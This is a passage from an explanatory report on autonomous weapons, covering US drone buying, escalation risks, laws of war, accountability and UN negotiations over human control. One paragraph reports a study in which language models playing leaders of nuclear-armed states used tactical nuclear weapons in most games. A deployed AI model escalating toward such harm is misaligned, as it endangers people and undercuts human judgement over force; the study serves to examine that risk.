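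The Pentagon replies that drones change too quickly for ordinary purchasing. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that the department did not want to choose one design and buy it forever. The analyst Samuel Bendett says developers in Russia and Ukraine now create and test new designs in weeks or months. A large stockpile could be out of date before anyone uses it. In June, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, suggested that the department may buy fewer traditional weapons to pay for drones if the reconciliation bill fails (Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

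### Factories and testing

Hegseth expects the military to handle "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and eventually millions. Deliveries have been much slower. In March 2026 eleven companies won places in the first round of a Pentagon competition, then received orders for 22,320 FPV drones due within four and a half months. After more than five months they had delivered 13,440, or 60%, and only three companies had finished (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). The whole order equals about four days of Ukraine's production in 2024.

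Roblin thinks a shortage of motors, batteries, sensors and chips probably explains the slow deliveries. Russia and Ukraine build millions of drones a year from cheap Chinese parts, but American law bars the US military from using those parts. Pentagon officials knew this and placed the orders partly to persuade suppliers to expand. The delays may therefore be temporary, but in the meantime China, the main reason the United States entered this competition, has the advantage.

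Buying weapons faster also makes it easier to miss faults. In July the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that staff cuts in the Pentagon's testing office meant weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness and survivability (Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The finding covers weapons in general, but it matters especially for autonomous ones because their failures may appear only in untested conditions.

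Hegseth also put uncrewed systems under a single manager in July (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he wants to establish by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that can adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars.

### Programmes in other countries

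Russia had about 2,000 military drones before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bendett estimates that it used up to four million in 2024, compared with about 1.5 million for Ukraine. Most were expendable. The totals are weak evidence of autonomy, because people flew most of the drones. Volunteers and start-ups now do much of the development that a few large Russian companies once controlled. Both countries have created a separate military branch for uncrewed systems.

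China's programme is harder to measure because the government doesn't publish a comparable budget. China displayed several large uncrewed combat aircraft at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, but a parade can't show how well they fly or whether they can select targets. China's clearest strength is manufacturing. The country can also limit what others build, and has banned the sale of some important drone parts to Ukraine.

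European governments have focused much of their effort on defending against drones and supplying Ukraine. In October 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Drone Defence Initiative, with a first version due by the end of 2026 and a complete one a year later. The German company Helsing announced in February 2025 that it would build 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine. The drones use AI to stay on course and find targets despite jamming, but Helsing says a person decides whether to strike.

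### Could automated forces start a war by accident?

The former Pentagon official Paul Scharre has compared the danger of accidental escalation to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down about 9% within minutes before they recovered. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but nobody has similar authority over fighting between two countries.

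Suppose two countries have armed drones patrolling near each other, and each drone may return fire. One drone mistakes a fishing boat's radar for an attack and shoots. The size of the exchange depends on how many further shots each shot provokes. If the average is 0.5, the exchange will probably end after about two shots. If it is 1.2, there will be about 32 shots on average after ten rounds of replies. At two seconds per round, ten rounds take 20 seconds, so officers may not understand what is happening until it is over.

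In this simple model, slower machines would give people more time to intervene, but rules that reduce the number of replies could stop the exchange without human intervention. For example, the rules might allow only the drone under attack to return fire, and only once. However, a commander who expects a real attack will want looser rules, so the limits may disappear in a crisis, when they matter most.

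*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND Corporation study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which people played the United States, its Asian allies and China in a future crisis. All sides used many autonomous systems, and players changed how much autonomy their forces had to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. The study also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, since putting people at risk shows commitment.

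The wargame showed a plausible way for a crisis to escalate out of control, but it can't show how often this would happen. It was a single exploratory game, and participants had to imagine how future machines would behave. There was no matching game without autonomous systems, so some of the escalation might have happened anyway.

In a newer test, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed countries. His 2026 paper, *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. But Payne tested chatbots as national leaders, not software that controls weapons, and newer models have replaced the ones he used. The game's rules and scenarios may also have encouraged escalation. His results are a reason not to let such models make strategic decisions, but they are weak evidence of what would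 happen between two groups of patrol drones.

Evidence also suggests that uncrewed weapons can calm a crisis. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran wargames with national security professionals and found that they showed more restraint after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. When Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In both cases, however, people made the decisions and had time to think.

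### Does it make war easier to start?

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that robots could make it easier for governments to go to war by reducing the risk to their own soldiers. Voters may pay less attention to a war in which few of their own troops die, even though people in the country under attack are still killed.

The argument is plausible for limited strikes, and the United States has long used remotely piloted drones in countries where it would have been reluctant to send troops. But those drones already keep their pilots out of danger, so letting software choose the target adds little safety. It could still make a difference by allowing a government to fight on a larger scale with few trained operators.

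Cheap drones can also make an invasion less attractive by helping a smaller country defend itself. Ukraine, for example, has used drones to make up for having fewer soldiers than Russia. So autonomy could make small attacks more likely and conquest more difficult. There is too little experience with autonomous weapons to know which effect is larger.

### Spread to armed groups

Armed groups already use drones. The Islamic State dropped grenades from small quadcopters during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Yemen's Houthis have launched long-range attack drones at Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. People steered the quadcopters, and a long-range drone can reach a fixed target by following stored coordinates, so neither kind of attack required AI.

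Adding autonomy to drones is getting easier. Guidance modules are cheap, and Ukrainian engineers build much of their targeting software from open-source image-recognition programs. Export controls on large missiles don't cover such equipment.

CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption makes the software much harder to copy. A captured Ukrainian drone therefore may not give an armed group working AI guidance. The group would also need training images, explosives and people who can make the parts work together. Russia's drone in Zaporizhzhia is a worrying exception, because Ukrainian officials say its software was not encrypted.

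Armies need software reliable enough to avoid hitting their own troops and, if they follow the law, civilians. A group that wants to kill people in a crowd doesn't have this concern, so crude software that recognises any human figure would be enough. Poor accuracy is therefore a reason for armies to hold back, but governments have less reason to assume it will deter terrorists.

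## Can an autonomous weapon obey the laws of war, and who answers when it fails?

A commander can use an autonomous weapon lawfully where little can change between launch and strike, for example against tanks in an empty desert. This is much harder on a road with civilian traffic, and hardest against people, who may surrender or be wounded before the strike. If the weapon kills civilians, courts can punish an officer who knew it could not tell targets apart, but they often cannot punish anyone if everyone took reasonable care. Some philosophers and lawyers also object to machines choosing whom to kill, even when the killing is lawful.

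### A bus that carried troops

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. Suppose a commander learns that the enemy is moving troops by bus. At 10:00 the commander sends an autonomous drone to attack military vehicles and buses in a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for two hours.

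| Time | What the bus is doing | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:10 | Carrying soldiers to the front | Military objective |
| 10:30 | Driving back empty | Probably civilian, unless the enemy plans to use it again |
| 11:15 | Carrying families away from the fighting | Civilian |

The bus has the same shape and gives off much the same heat each time, so a target profile based on those features can't distinguish the lawful strike from the unlawful ones.

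Distinction depends on what counts as a military objective. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by nature, but a bus qualifies by use only while it serves the enemy's forces. An empty bus might still qualify by purpose, meaning its intended future use, but the commander would need evidence that the enemy planned to use it for military action. If there is doubt, the protocol presumes that an object civilians normally use is civilian.

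The commander doesn't know which bus the drone will find, or when. The ICRC therefore argues that before activating the drone, the commander must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time, allowing for foreseeable changes. No commander could be satisfied of that if the target list includes buses. If it doesn't, the main question is whether the software might mistake a bus for a military vehicle. In the ICRC's view, a commander who doesn't know what else could trigger a strike is launching an indiscriminate attack. Even a highly accurate detector can flag mostly civilian vehicles where military traffic is rare.

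Even if a drone correctly finds a tank, attacking it may be disproportionate because a full bus is next to it. Schmitt and Thurnher, both then at the US Naval War College, note in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that armed forces already estimate civilian harm from a weapon's blast, the buildings nearby and the number of people likely to be inside. They suggest that software could make the same estimate. Judging the military advantage is harder, because destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

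They suggest that a person could set a limit before launch, such as one expected civilian death for a tank in intense fighting. The drone should then leave the tank alone when the bus arrives, provided its sensors can detect the passengers. The law judges an attack by what the commander could reasonably expect, so deaths on an unexpected bus would not make it disproportionate, but a commander should expect a bus on a regular bus route.

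Under the rule of precautions, the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch, so instructions given in advance are not enough.

| Question | What the commander can judge before launch | What depends on later events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the target military? | Tanks are, buses only sometimes | Who is using the bus when the drone finds it |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Usual traffic, blast radius, value of a tank | Who is near the tank, and how much destroying it still matters |
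| Can someone stop the attack? | Whether to choose a drone with a radio link and a time limit | Whether the link works and anyone notices the bus |

A shorter mission leaves less time for circumstances to change. If civilian buses cross the area at random, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one appears is 15% in ten minutes and 86% in two hours.

The commander may also have to choose a different weapon. The ICRC and Schmitt and Thurnher agree that the law can require a weapon under human control if it would do the job as well with less harm to civilians. If a pilot with a video link could attack the troops without much extra risk, the commander shouldn't send a drone that can't recognise the families. Jamming may rule out using the pilot, so the same drone attack could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another.

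### Would machines do better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin expects robots to hold their fire longer than frightened soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he also argues that robots could have better sensors than people and combine information from more sources before firing. They might avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. This may have contributed to the *Vincennes* crew's decision to shoot down an airliner. Robots working alongside soldiers could record war crimes, which might discourage some of them. If robots eventually follow the law better than people, Arkin thinks there may be a moral duty to use them.

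This is a prediction about future machines, and Arkin expects progress "not soon and not easily". One of the unsolved problems Arkin lists is recognising fighters who can no longer defend themselves. In another article, Arkin limits the proposal to high-intensity wars between states and to narrow missions such as guarding a perimeter, countering snipers or clearing rooms. Clearing rooms is a surprising choice, since the people inside may be civilians or may want to surrender.

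The law forbids attacks on anyone who is surrendering, unconscious or too badly wounded to fight. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle can look much like one about to raise it. States also don't agree on a single signal for surrender. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

Civilians can be just as hard to judge. A camera would record the same theft whether someone stole weapons from a base to sell for personal profit or to help the enemy, but only the second thief loses legal protection, for as long as they are taking part in the fighting. The ICRC warns that attacking people with large numbers of weapons that can't recognise surrender could violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

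People make these mistakes too. In 1994, the pilots of two American F-15s passed close to a pair of US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and still shot them down. Schmitt and Thurnher also point out that pilots lawfully fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see, without being able to judge anyone's intentions. They argue that the law should not demand more of a machine than of a person.

That is fair, but Arkin's comparison with a frightened soldier favours the machine. A drone pilot in a distant shelter doesn't need to shoot in self-defence either, and can wait to see whether a soldier surrenders. The better test is whether an autonomous weapon would follow the law more reliably than a remote pilot. Where jamming cuts the pilot's link, the comparison should be with whatever weapon the army would use instead.

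### Is existing law enough?

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that an autonomous weapon can obey the laws of war. They distinguish between a weapon that is always unlawful and one that an army uses unlawfully. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could have lawfully fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that can't tell a tank from a bus could be lawful to use in a remote desert but not on a road with mixed traffic. People still make the legal judgements before launch, but the more time passes between those judgements and the strike, the harder it is to defend the launch as reasonable.

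Several governments, including those of the United States and Russia, have argued in the UN talks that existing law is sufficient. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies, and thinks that the law, read rigorously, already imposes many of the limits the ICRC wants. But governments disagree about what the law requires, so the ICRC wants a treaty that spells it out.

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons but not all, as its official Laurent Gisel stressed in August, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The ban would cover weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest, including by allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

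That last restriction would forbid an autonomous attack on the bus at 10:10, when it is full of soldiers and existing law might allow the attack. An army that moved its troops in buses would gain some protection, although piloted drones could still attack them. But soldiers would find the rule easier to follow than a duty to be reasonable, and investigators could more easily establish whether someone broke it.

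Opponents and supporters of a ban both once relied partly on the fact that the weapons did not yet exist. Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "left the drawing board". The ICRC says a ban on targeting people would work best if adopted before anyone develops such weapons. Reports of self-targeting drones in Ukraine, including the disputed "Terminator" trial, weaken Schmitt and Thurnher's argument and suggest that little time remains for the early ban the ICRC prefers.

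For attacks on military equipment, the two positions are fairly close, and a treaty would mostly make the law clearer. The ICRC has a stronger case for new law on weapons that target people, because a commander can avoid most civilian traffic by limiting where and when the weapon operates, but can't know before launch which enemy soldiers will surrender.

### Checking a weapon before use

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon's use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its policy requires one legal review before formal development of an autonomous weapon and another before troops receive it.

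Reviewers look at the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. US Air Force lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans it, whether its design causes needless injury and whether troops can direct it at a military target. They do not usually assess proportionality, because that depends on the particular attack. A drone could therefore pass its review and still be unlawful to use against a target on a road beside a civilian bus.

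The ICRC says that a significant change to a weapon requires a new review, as do Schmitt and Thurnher. This is manageable for a missile that gets a new warhead every ten years. But developers retrain image-recognition software whenever the enemy changes its decoys or vehicles. A network that has learned to ignore a new decoy may also have become worse at recognising buses, and reviewers can't see this in its code as easily as they can see a new warhead in a drawing.

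Testing can reveal the problem, but it takes time. To be 95% confident that the software flags fewer than one in 1,000 civilian buses, testers need about 3,000 varied examples with no mistakes. They would have to repeat the test after each retraining, and also test trucks, ambulances and every other type of vehicle likely to be in the area. An army that updates its drones every week will be tempted to call each change minor and skip the retest.

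Weapons that keep learning after launch are even harder to review, because no reviewer can test what the software has not yet learned. The ICRC considers weapons whose functioning can change in this way likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Schmitt and Thurnher are less worried about the difficulty of reviews in general, and say lawyers already handle other complicated weapons by working with engineers. Their argument may hold for software that stays fixed between reviews, but it is much less convincing for software that changes faster than anyone can test it.

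### Who is responsible?

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame. Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, starts from the principle that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that we owe this to the dead out of respect, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why.

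Sparrow then imagines an intelligent aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It makes no targeting error and acts for its own reasons, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime.

Blaming the programmers would be fair if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army about the risk, and a machine that learns from experience can act in ways they did not intend and could not have predicted. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after growing up and leaving home.

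The officer who launched the aircraft accepted a risk, like a gunner whose shells may land in the wrong place. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for those choices.

The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself, but punishment requires something that can suffer, and Sparrow doubts that a machine ever will. If a machine could suffer, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong because it is unfair either to the victims or to the officer who takes the blame. Child soldiers pose a similar problem because they act too independently for their commanders to fully control them, but are too young to be held fully responsible.

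The argument does not fit today's drones well. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are like artillery that may go astray. A drone that matches pictures to a list does not act for reasons of its own. The Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, for example, reportedly looked for types of object that people had listed. But there is still a more ordinary gap in responsibility, because criminal law may not cover anyone's part in a mistake.

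Schmitt and Thurnher reply that people can be prosecuted for programming a weapon to commit war crimes, or for using one that can't recognise civilians where civilians and fighters mix. Their superiors are also liable under command responsibility if they knew or should have known about the crime and failed to prevent or punish it. An officer who knew that families used the buses and left buses on the target list could therefore face trial.

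An officer who had good reason to believe the software would ignore buses probably could not be convicted of a war crime if it struck one. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. *Filling the Empty Box*, a paper from the European Society of International Law, warns that unpredictable weapons could make the required mental state impossible to prove. Command responsibility doesn't solve the problem, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one.

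Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This answers part of Sparrow's objection, since the person would have agreed to take the blame. It could also make a minister more careful about approving the weapon. But criminal courts punish people for what they did and knew, so agreeing in advance to take the blame would not make someone guilty.

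A state must answer for violations by its armed forces, and may owe compensation, even if no individual is guilty. But if the commander took every feasible precaution and the software failed unforeseeably, there may have been no violation. Victims can also rarely sue a foreign state in court, and often depend on the military that attacked them to investigate. The US military rejected the claim of the Syrian farm worker who lost an arm after Maven detected his vehicle.

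The manufacturer could face a product liability suit if a software defect caused the deaths. Schmitt and Thurnher don't think designers should face war crimes charges unless they built the weapon to commit such crimes, but a civil suit doesn't require proof of that intent. But in the United States, contractors have a defence if they followed government-approved specifications and warned the government of known dangers, and courts are reluctant to hear claims about combat. Even a successful suit would only provide money and wouldn't establish who decided to take the risk.

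The *Vincennes* case shows how little these forms of accountability can achieve even when people make the decision. The US Navy did not court-martial anyone for shooting down the airliner in 1988. American courts dismissed a suit by victims' relatives against the government and companies involved in building the ship's air-defence system. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million, without accepting legal liability. Autonomous weapons would widen the existing gap in accountability and make it easier for each person involved to blame someone else or the software.

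### Should a machine decide to kill at all?

Another objection is that a machine should not decide to kill, however accurate its software is and even if a court could always find someone responsible. Christof Heyns, a UN investigator, argued in 2013 that a person should make that decision and bear its moral weight. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that the rights to life and due process create a duty not to delegate the decision, and that a person must judge in every case whether lethal force is legitimate.

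Sparrow later defended a version of this objection in *Robots and respect*, while conceding that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics admit. The argument rests on respect for enemies as people, which Sparrow considers part of the moral basis for distinguishing fighters from civilians.

Critics reply that killing with ordinary weapons is no more respectful than killing with autonomous ones. A response also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016) argues that there is no real moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. An artillery crew that shells a wood, for example, may know nothing about the soldiers hiding there. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* likewise rejects the claim that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle, whether because they leave a responsibility gap or because machines can't act for the right reasons.

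*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* offers a test of respect for dignity that machines could in principle pass. An attack in a just war meets the test's basic standard if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes fighters from civilians, doesn't target civilians and minimises incidental harm to them. Heyns and Asaro would probably object that this test considers only behaviour, when what matters to them is that a person considered the decision.

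The artillery example is a serious problem for the objection. But the gunners chose to fire on that wood at that moment and could have decided not to, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a target description and an area, and may never know that anyone in particular was about to die. Landmines work in much the same way, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, though mainly because of the harm to civilians.

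The scope of the objection is also unclear. A tank has a crew, so a drone that destroys tanks by itself kills people whom nobody individually considered. The ICRC's proposed ban would still allow that, because the target profile describes the vehicle rather than its crew. ESIL applies the principle of dignity to decisions about property as well as life, which would rule out even an autonomous attack on an empty truck.

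The two sides would disagree most sharply if an autonomous weapon were shown to kill fewer civilians than any available alternative. Arkin would then see a duty to use it, while Asaro would still oppose it and would have to accept that more civilians might die as a result.

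## What would human control of an autonomous weapon require?

Human control would require people to limit what the weapon can attack, where, for how long and how many times, and to understand it well enough to predict the results. They would not always have to watch the weapon or approve each strike. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) called for "control and human judgment" in a report it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report does not ban weapons that target people, and governments disagree about whether its wording adds anything to existing law.

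### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that people would always control its weapons, and Article 36 wanted to know what kind of control would count. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls the weapon in a sense, but may know nothing about the target.

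In a paper for diplomats later that year, Article 36 set out three requirements. The people responsible for an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. One of them must start the attack by a deliberate act, and they must be accountable for what happens.

Article 36 wanted this control over each individual attack, so what an officer must know depends on what counts as one attack. An officer with a general understanding of the weapon and the area could meet the requirements at launch if a four-hour patrol is a single attack. If every strike is a separate attack, the officer needs information about each target, which the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't have.

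Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) later proposed building the rules around the weapon's target profile, which gives governments something more concrete to regulate. But the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a November statement, still uses the older phrase, urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology tried to work out what makes control meaningful. They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from their own way of deciding and that way of deciding responds to reasons. They adapted this into two conditions for machines, which they called tracking and tracing.

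Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander has good reason to destroy a rocket launcher, but its crew surrenders before the drone arrives. A drone that attacks anyway fails to track the moral reason to spare them. The system includes the people around the machine, so it can still track that reason if the software misses the surrender but an operator sees it and calls off the strike.

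Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose an army updates a drone's software overnight and nobody explains the new version to the officer who launches it. The engineers know nothing about the mission and the officer doesn't understand the software, so the condition probably fails.

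Neither condition requires a person in the loop. A naval gun that shoots only at incoming missiles may meet both without anyone approving its shots. Having a person review a machine's proposals may not satisfy either condition if the reviewer approves them in seconds.

The tracing condition also turns Robert Sparrow's worry about responsibility into a practical rule that an army shouldn't use the weapon if it can't identify such a person. In Geneva, the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise argues that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control.

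The theory's main weakness is that it has no threshold. Every weapon responds to some reasons and misses others, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how many it may miss. An officer needs a rule that can be checked before launch.

### Control or judgement?

Some governments would rather require human judgement than human control. In May 2025 the United States told the GGE that human control was a new term, that international humanitarian law (IHL) didn't require it, and that states interpreted it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The United States also opposed combining judgement and control in a single standard. It wanted the group to spell out existing law and specific measures for following it.

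The difference between judgement and control matters most after launch. An officer can exercise judgement once, by deciding that a patrol is lawful, and then be unable to act if they later change their mind. Control implies that people can still limit or stop what the weapon does, or at least that they have set limits it can't exceed.

In December 2025 the rolling text, the working draft of the GGE on LAWS, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 this had become "control and human judgment". In the new order, "human" clearly describes only the judgement, which leaves room for control by software limits or military procedures.

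Israel welcomed the change for roughly that reason, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. Israel said the old phrase could lead people to think that someone must keep controlling the weapon throughout its operation, when people can also exercise judgement as they design the system, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Britain likewise described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls a state needs. Portugal had insisted that control must be inherently human. Canada preferred the old wording but would accept the new one if the text still made people responsible for deciding how much control an attack needs.

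Singapore objected to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. It argued that constant human control contradicts the idea of autonomy.

According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC wasn't asking for constant control either. It told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which doesn't necessarily mean controlling the weapon directly. A ship's crew can control a gun's effects by setting it to shoot only at fast objects approaching the ship, and switching it on only when they expect an attack. Singapore's example is a good argument against requiring constant supervision, but not against human control as the ICRC understands it.

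### Applying the measures to a patrol drone

The December draft defined control through measures that an officer could set or check. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, and ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it deactivates or destroys itself.

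Suppose a commander sends out a drone with four small missiles to find rocket launchers. The drone attacks any vehicle that matches its target profile, without further human approval. The same aircraft can be under fairly tight human control or almost none.

| Setting | Keeps control | Loses control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target type | Rocket launchers | Any large truck |
| Area | 25 square kilometres of evacuated land, scouted that morning | 400 square kilometres, including villages |
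| Duration | 30 minutes | Four hours |
| Strikes | One, then it needs new approval | All four missiles |
| Changes to the mission | Only its route and height | Can add new types of target if it finds no launcher |
| Stopping | Radio link, and it disarms itself if the link fails | Keeps attacking if the link fails |

This example uses invented figures to show how much the settings matter. The drone flies at 100 kilometres per hour and sees a strip one kilometre wide, so in half an hour it searches 50 square kilometres, covering the small area twice. If it sees one civilian vehicle for every ten square kilometres searched, it will see five per patrol. If the software mistakes 0.2% of them for launchers, it will make, on average, about one false match in every 100 patrols.

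A four-hour patrol multiplies the expected number of false matches by eight. Flying over villages, where there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, multiplies it by another 20. If the broader target profile raises the error rate to 2%, the number increases another tenfold. Together, these changes raise it from 0.01 to 16, which is more than the number of missiles the drone carries.

Because these effects multiply, a stricter limit on one setting can offset a looser limit on another. An army that needs a four-hour patrol could keep the risk the same by choosing an area with an eighth of the traffic. This supports Canada's argument that the right measures depend on the context and need not all apply at once. The ICRC accepts that the details will vary but insists that every autonomous weapon needs all of the measures. The patrol drone example also gives the ICRC some support, because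 each limit guards against a different kind of failure.

The limit on area, for example, helps because the commander can find out who is in a small area before launch. It doesn't reduce the number of vehicles the drone examines per hour, since the drone keeps flying at the same speed. The limit also depends on accurate navigation. If jamming cuts off satellite navigation and the drone flies one degree off course, it will be about 900 metres off after 50 kilometres. To be safe, the commander would have to keep it that far inside every edge of the five-by-five-kilometre square, leaving only about 40% of the area to search.

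Limiting a drone to one strike prevents it from repeating a mistake, though it doesn't make that strike any more likely to be right. If the software mistakes one type of farm vehicle for a launcher, it will probably make the same mistake with the next vehicle of that type. The limit means someone can look at the result before the drone attacks again.

The ability to deactivate a weapon is less useful if nobody can tell that something is wrong. A radio link helps only if it works and the person at the other end has enough information and time to use it. A timer works without a link and would satisfy the December draft, but it can't deactivate the weapon early if refugees enter the area.

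The rule against changing the mission also needs interpretation. A drone that flies around a storm is still doing what the commander approved, while one that starts hunting trucks because it has found no launchers is not. Self-protection is harder to classify. Dodging a missile doesn't change the mission, but a drone that fires at whatever tracked it with radar is attacking a type of target the commander may never have considered.

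Even the tight settings leave the software to judge whether a particular object is a lawful target. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that the duty to verify a target applies to the particular object under attack. A commander may know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that doesn't establish that the vehicle on the camera is a launcher. A 2026 working paper by the legal scholar Aurel Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and identifying the individual object. It concludes that nobody can complete all four steps when they activate the weapon.

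This suggests that careful planning isn't always enough. The patrol isn't necessarily unlawful, because the law requires attackers to do what is feasible, and a very reliable sensor might be the best available check. But the case for leaving the last step to the software is weak if an operator could look at the vehicle through the drone's camera before the drone fires.

### How the UN text defines an autonomous weapon

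The GGE's September report changed several important parts of the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 rolling text | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of the system | "Functionally integrated" | "Operating together" |
| What it can do | Identify, select and engage a target | The same, in a way that kills |
| Targets people have chosen | No express exclusion | Excluded if people chose the specific target or group |
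| Role of people | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Making and transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with exceptions | Paragraph removed |
| Limit to military objects | Included | Removed |
| Ban on targeting people | None | None |

According to Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the new definition describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The system must be able to do this without an operator's intervention and "in a way that results in loss of life".

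A few hours before the group adopted the report, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood this paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition by calling a drone a reconnaissance aircraft if the drone can also find and kill people by itself.

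The reference to loss of life was a compromise. In an earlier debate, according to the United Nations transcript, Israel and Greece wanted the definition to mention lethal force, while Belgium feared this would exclude cyber weapons and weapons designed not to kill. Denmark pointed out that the IHL rules on weapons don't depend on whether a weapon is lethal. In den Bosch's reading reduces the exclusion Belgium feared, because a drone that could kill still counts when it attacks an empty truck, though a system that can only burn out electronics probably doesn't.

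Sari criticises the phrase "operating together" as too loose. Under the older phrase, "functionally integrated", a component seemed to belong to the weapon only if the weapon needed it. A military weather station may supply data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, one sensor may detect a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari warns that states might have to treat all these parts as components of an autonomous weapon and put them through legal review, and says it is unclear whether the group intended this.

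In den Bosch told delegates that the new phrase meant the same as the old one but avoided terms that delegates understood differently. Sari's objection is still reasonable, because lawyers reading the text in ten years may look at its wording before they look for the chair's explanation.

### When people have chosen the target

A system falls outside the definition when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or "specific group of targets". Such a system is close to what the United States calls a semi-autonomous weapon.

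In den Bosch gave the example of a particular formation that the attackers have identified. If they give the system only a category, such as tanks, and it selects which ones to attack, it is still an autonomous weapon. The exclusion therefore depends on how people use the system, while the rest of the definition depends on what the system can do. The patrol drone is an autonomous weapon when it searches for launchers, but not when an officer sends it to destroy a launcher that scouts have seen on a certain bridge.

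Norway understood the exclusion quite narrowly. Its example of a specific group, recorded in the United Nations transcript, was a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road, whose members belong together because they are in the same place at the same time. In Norway's reading, three individually identified soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, so a weapon sent after them would still count as autonomous. Under In den Bosch's later explanation, the only test is whether the attackers determined the group themselves, which might lead to the opposite answer.

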